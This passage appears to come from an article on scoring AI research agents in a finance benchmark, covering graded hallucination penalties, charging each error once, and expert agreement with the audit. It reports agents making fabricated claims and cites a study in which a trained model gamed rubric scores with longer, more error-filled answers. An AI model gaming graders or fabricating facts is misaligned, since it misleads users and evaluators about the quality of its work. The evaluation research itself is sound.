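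| Verified but ungrounded | No | It is true | A correct definition of the cost of capital that no tool had returned |
| Unverified | No | Not enough to tell | Core property assets yield 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high |
| Hallucinated | No | It is false | Shares in the toy company Pop Mart were up 16.6% for the year, when they were down about 17% |

Only refuted claims cost points. A refuted claim can lower the score even if it is grounded, like the inflation figure, since it misleads the reader wherever it came from. If no negative criterion already covers the error, the deduction depends on how much damage it does:

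| Severity | Effect on the answer | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Doesn't weaken what the question asks for | 3 |
| Major | Weakens a substantive fact, explanation or comparison | 12 |
| Critical | Reverses the main conclusion, invalidates necessary evidence or breaks a key calculation | 25, and the score can't exceed 60 |

Machine translation research has precedents for grading errors by severity and for counting only the worst. *LQM* (2026) weights minor, major and critical translation errors at 1, 5 and 25. That scale is steeper than the one in *AgenticFinBench*, where a critical error counts about eight times as much as a minor one before the cap. Under the guidelines in *IndicMT Eval* (2022), annotators who find several errors in the same stretch of text mark only the most severe.

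To charge each error once, the scorer groups all the deductions that stem from the same mistake. It takes the largest and subtracts any credit that the mistake has already removed from positive criteria. Let $p_j$ be the deductions in group $g$ and $L_g$ the credit already lost. The remaining deduction is

$$D_g = \max\left(0,\ \max_j p_j - L_g\right)$$

In total, then, a mistake costs either its largest deduction or the credit it lost, whichever is greater. The quality score is

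$$Q = \min\left(M,\ \max\left(0,\ W - D^{\text{rub}} - D^{\text{hall}}\right)\right)$$

Here $W$ is the credit from positive criteria, $D^{\text{rub}}$ is the sum of the remaining rubric deductions, and $D^{\text{hall}}$ is the sum of the remaining audit deductions. $M$ is the lowest cap that applies, or 100 if none does. The audit can also withdraw credit for a positive criterion, but only if an error defeats the whole criterion. The rubric-only score, $B$, uses the same formula without the audit's findings.

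One task was to say what BITQ, an exchange-traded fund, invests in. An agent attributed the fund's fee to active stock selection, but the prospectus describes a passive index fund. No negative criterion covered this error, so $B$ was 92.5. The audit counted it as a major error for which the agent had not yet lost credit, and $Q$ was 80.5.

In another answer, the agent recommended what percentages of their money most individual investors should put into two precious-metals funds. This advice triggered a 25-point deduction and the cap of 60, and also failed a positive criterion worth 3.75 points. Charging the error once reduced the deduction to 21.25 points and left the answer with 68.64, which the cap lowered to 60. The full deduction would have left it with 64.89, so the final score would have been 60 either way.

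### The paracetamol answers rescored

The paracetamol example shows how this rule differs from a flat penalty. Each of the four answers earns 14 points on criteria unrelated to the daily maximum, and an answer that gives the right maximum earns 6 more. Suppose the benchmark also deducts 5 points for a false claim, and a checker has established that the trial in answer D doesn't exist.

| Answer | Rubric and safety penalty only | Flat 5 points more per false claim | Each error charged once |
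|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 grams (correct) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B: 2 grams (wrong but cautious) | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| C: 8 grams (dangerous) | 4 | −1 | 10 |
| D: 4 grams, citing an invented trial | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Both versions of the penalty break the tie between A and D. The flat version also takes 5 points from B and C, which have already lost 6 for their wrong figures. This is the double counting opponents complain about. When the scorer charges each error once, B loses nothing more, because the 6 points it has lost exceed the 5-point penalty. D loses the full 5 because it had lost nothing for its invention. The objection is therefore a good reason to account for what the rubric has already deducted, but not to leave out the penalty.

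But the rule raises the score of C, the dangerous answer, from 4 points to 10. C's largest deduction is the 10-point safety penalty, and the lost criterion already covers 6 of those points, so the penalty removes only 4 more. The gap between B and C shrinks from 10 points to 4. If the criterion for the daily maximum were worth 12 points, the gap would disappear, because both answers would lose 12 points and neither penalty would exceed that.

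This is less of a problem in *AgenticFinBench*. In the rubric for the Nvidia question, each positive criterion is worth 3 to 5 points, while a critical error deducts 25 and caps the score. In HealthBench, a positive criterion can be worth 10 points, as much as the largest deduction, so the same rule could completely cancel a safety deduction.

### Whether harm should cost extra

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) considers two criteria redundant if removing one would change only how many points are at stake, and not what the rubric evaluates. Without the safety penalty, B and C would tie at 14, so the penalty measures something that the accuracy criterion doesn't. A false-claim penalty on the dose would be redundant, because any answer with the wrong dose has already lost the points for accuracy. The same penalty on D's trial would not be redundant,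 because nothing else in the scoring covers that trial.

A designer could therefore deduct points once to cover both falsehood and incorrectness, and deduct more for harm. The four answers would then score 20, 14, 4 and 15. These seem the most sensible of the four sets of scores, because D no longer ties with A, B doesn't lose points twice for one wrong number, and C stays well below the rest.

Law examiners have dealt with this question for much longer. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, explains that German examination law forbids counting an error twice. If a candidate decides a preliminary question wrongly, the examiner must judge any reasoning that depends on that decision as if the decision were right, and count only new mistakes in that reasoning. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal cases, gives its model grader a similar instruction.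 Nagl reports that nobody has yet tested whether model graders of legal answers apply the principle correctly.

The German rule covers the consequences of an error, but examiners can still treat some errors as more serious than others. They can fail a script for a single "cardinal error", though they disagree about which errors qualify. Nagl cites a Polish study in which a model grader gave nearly full marks to judgments that the examining committee had failed for cardinal errors, even though the model had the committee's criteria and solution. This supports an extra deduction for serious harm, but Nagl points out that such a deduction is itself a grading decision and needs a reason. For C the reason is obvious, because 8 grams a day can destroy someone's liver.

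A larger safety penalty would be another solution. With a 16-point penalty for dangerous advice, charging each error once would also give C 4 points. The answer would then lose 16 points for the dangerous dose even if the rubric writer had made the dose criterion worth 2 or 12, whereas adding a 10-point penalty to the lost criterion would deduct 12 or 22. This makes the deduction for dangerous advice more consistent between questions, as long as the penalty is larger than any criterion it might overlap with.

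### What the audit changed

NashNova Research tested 18 configurations on all 230 tasks. Each combines a model, a level of reasoning effort and a harness, the program that gives the model tools and instructions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Pi harness ranked first on rubric scores alone. The audit lowered its average by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from fifth to first.

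| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-only score ($B$) | 95.42 | 89.47 |
| Score with the audit ($Q$) | 87.84 | 89.20 |
| Claims per answer | 126.8 | 46.2 |
| Claims that were hallucinated | 0.62% | 0.09% |
| Answers with at least one hallucinated claim | 41.7% | 3.0% |

The scorer gives credit for anything the rubric has already deducted, so the difference between $B$ and $Q$ contains only what the rubric missed. DeepSeek on Pi lost about 18 points for every answer with a hallucinated claim, more than the deduction for a major error. The eight configurations that hallucinated most often lost between 2.54 and 7.58 points on average. The audit would hardly have changed any score if rubrics already penalised the fabrications that matter, as opponents of a separate penalty assume.

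The audit barely affected some of the other models. The four GPT models on Codex CLI each lost at most 0.27 points, and at most 3.1% of their answers contained a hallucinated claim. For a benchmark that compares only models like these, opponents of a separate penalty are right that it adds little.

Fewer than one in 150 of DeepSeek's claims was hallucinated, but its answers were so long that two in five contained at least one hallucinated claim. The extra content may have helped it satisfy more criteria, much as the trained model in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* earned higher rubric scores with longer answers that contained more errors. The model wasn't the only cause, since the same DeepSeek model hallucinated in 13.0% of its answers on Codex CLI and came second overall.

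The final order of the top three configurations is uncertain. They are within 0.6 points of each other, and the 95% intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI (87.61 to 90.71) and DeepSeek on Pi (85.87 to 89.64) overlap. But DeepSeek's fall of 7.58 points is much too large to be grading noise, since a configuration's average typically varied by about 0.26 points when NashNova Research repeated the evaluation three times on 100 questions.

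The audit deducted more points on harder tasks, with the average deduction rising from 1.09 points on simple retrieval to 2.90 on tasks that called for comprehensive research or an investment plan. Testing only easy questions would therefore underestimate how much a benchmark's rubric misses.

### Expert preferences and flat penalties

A changed ranking is an improvement only if the new order is better. Financial experts compared pairs of answers without seeing the scores or the names of the models. NashNova Research then counted how often each scoring method agreed with them, on random pairs and on pairs that the audit had put in the opposite order:

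| Scoring method | Random pairs | Pairs the audit reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only ($B$) | 67.8% | 19.9% |
| Flat 8 points per hallucinated claim | 71.3% | 54.7% |
| Graded penalties, each error charged once ($Q$) | 73.3% | 66.1% |

On the reversed pairs, the experts agreed with $Q$ more than three times as often as with $B$, and judged the remaining 14% to be ties. This is good evidence that the audit picks up errors that matter to experts. On random pairs the improvement was only 5.5 points, because the audit leaves most pairs in the same order. The experts agreed with $Q$ about as often as they agreed with each other, which was 71% of the time.

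The graded penalties beat the flat one by 11.4 points on reversed pairs, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 18.7. The choice of penalty can also affect which system wins. The published rates imply that DeepSeek on Pi made about 181 hallucinated claims and GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI about 10. Deducting 8 points for each claim would have left the two almost level at about 89.1, instead of 1.36 points apart.

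It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from charging each error once. Unlike the flat penalty, $Q$ also varies the deduction with severity, caps the score for critical errors and penalises false claims that the agent copied from a source. To isolate the effect of the charge-once rule, somebody would have to compare scores with and without it while keeping the severities and caps.

### How reliable the audit was

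The experts also checked samples of the audit's verdicts and of the grader's rubric verdicts. Two experts labelled each item, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Verdict | Evaluator agreed with the experts' final label | The two experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the trace supports a claim | 92.33% | 93.13% |
| Whether evidence confirms or refutes it | 91.62% | 90.31% |
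| Whether an answer meets a positive criterion | 87.14% | 86.37% |
| Whether it triggers a negative criterion | 84.84% | 85.37% |

Experts agreed more closely about claims than about criteria, which is evidence against the premise that open-ended checks vary more than rubric grading. But a model had already chosen the claims, so the figures don't cover disagreements about which claims to check. The figures also combine every kind of verdict, and refuted claims are rare. The evaluator could therefore agree with the experts on 91.62% of verdicts and still be wrong about a larger share of its refutations than of its verdicts overall.

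Without the outside evidence, GPT-6 Astra on Codex CLI, which often stated correct facts without looking them up, would have had the highest share of false alarms, at 91.45%. About 1,190 of its claims were ungrounded, but the evidence refuted only two of them. A penalty for ungrounded claims would have made it look nearly five times worse per claim than DeepSeek on Pi, even though DeepSeek hallucinated far more often.

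Requiring a refutation, by contrast, is too lenient. Unverified claims made up 26.0% of Seed-2.1-pro's claims, and it lost no points for them. Finance also suits this kind of audit, because official filings can directly contradict a false figure. In medicine, D's 5-point penalty depends on a checker being willing to conclude that the trial doesn't exist.

The benchmark's heavy reliance on one family of models is another weakness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drafted the rubrics, extracted the claims and graded the criteria, and it also powers four of the 18 configurations. NashNova Research had another company's model regrade 100 questions and found that DeepSeek's grading favoured its own configurations by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. That test covered only the rubric criteria, not the audit, which an older DeepSeek model carried out. The older model can't have favoured DeepSeek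 configurations by much, though, given how far DeepSeek on Pi fell.

The experts checked individual verdicts, but not how severe each error was or which deductions belonged to the same mistake. Both decisions can change a score substantially. If the scorer counts one major error as two, the answer loses 24 points instead of 12.
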